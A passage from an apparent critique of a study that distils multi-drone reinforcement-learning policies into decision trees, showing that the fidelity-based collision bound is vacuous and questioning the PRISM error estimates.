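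The strongest evidence about the networks in this study comes from the 10,000 episodes. The measured collision rate was 0.2%, with a margin of 0.09 points, which is well below the 1% limit and does not depend on the trees or on PRISM. The tree analysis can help engineers understand the policy, but it adds little to the statistical case for the networks' safety.

### Deriving a bound from fidelity

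Farooq and Iqbal also state a theoretical bound. If a tree reaches a bad state with probability p, disagrees with its network at a rate ε, and runs for H steps, then

probability that the network reaches a bad state ≤ p + Hε

The added term is an upper bound on the chance of a first disagreement between the tree and the network, the same bound used in the analysis of plain imitation. If both policies start in the same state and meet the same random events, they must disagree before the network can reach a bad state that the tree avoids. The bound requires measuring ε on the states that arise in actual runs, weighted by how often they occur.

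With H = 200 and ε = 0.021, the added term is 4.2. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the bound gives no information, as Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge. The same 4.2 is also the expected number of disagreements per run if we compare the tree's action with the network's at every state the network visits. At 97.9% fidelity, the two policies almost always disagree at least once in a run.

Certifying the 1% collision limit from the tree's 0.3% would require Hε to be at most 0.007, so ε could be at most 0.000035, or one disagreement in about 28,600 decisions (99.9965% fidelity). The study's held-out set of 20,000 states was too small to confirm such a low rate. If a test finds no disagreements in n independent states, one can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n, so the test would need roughly 86,000 states.

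The requirement is even stricter for a team. Farooq and Iqbal measure fidelity separately for each drone, but the team's run changes as soon as any drone disagrees with its tree. For five drones, the added term is therefore 5 × 200 × 0.021 = 21, and the largest acceptable ε falls to 0.000007.

The bound is so loose because it counts every disagreement as if it caused a crash. In VIPER's terms, most disagreements do not occur in critical states. Farooq and Iqbal found that 68% occurred where at least three other drones were within communication range and only 7% when another drone was within a distance of 2, which probably explains why the collision rates were so close. However, a harmless disagreement can still lead the network into a different part of the grid, where it may encounter dangers that the tree did not, so a proof must also account for the other 93%. Even the 7% would amount to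 about 1.5 disagreements per team run, still too many for a bound of this form.

The PRISM result for the trees also relies on an unproved random model of the other drones. Farooq and Iqbal estimate that this model could add an error of up to 0.08 percentage points for each pair of drones. For seven drones, which form 21 pairs, the total is 1.68 points. This exceeds the 1% limit on collision probability even before adding the estimated probability of 0.41%, although Farooq and Iqbal say the probability stays well below the limit. For five drones, the calculation gives 0.3 + 10 × 0.08 = 1.1%, also above the limit.

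The figure of 0.08 comes from halving the calibration data and measuring how much the collision estimate changed. If that was the change in the team's total, multiplying it by the number of pairs overstates the error, and the true probability may well be below 1%. But the error could also be larger than the change seen in one such test.

Farooq and Iqbal suggest replacing the estimated probabilities with confidence intervals, which they expect would raise the verified collision bound from 0.3% to about 0.8%. That would make the result for the trees more reliable, but extending it to the networks would still require a separate limit on how much harm can result when the networks and trees choose different actions.
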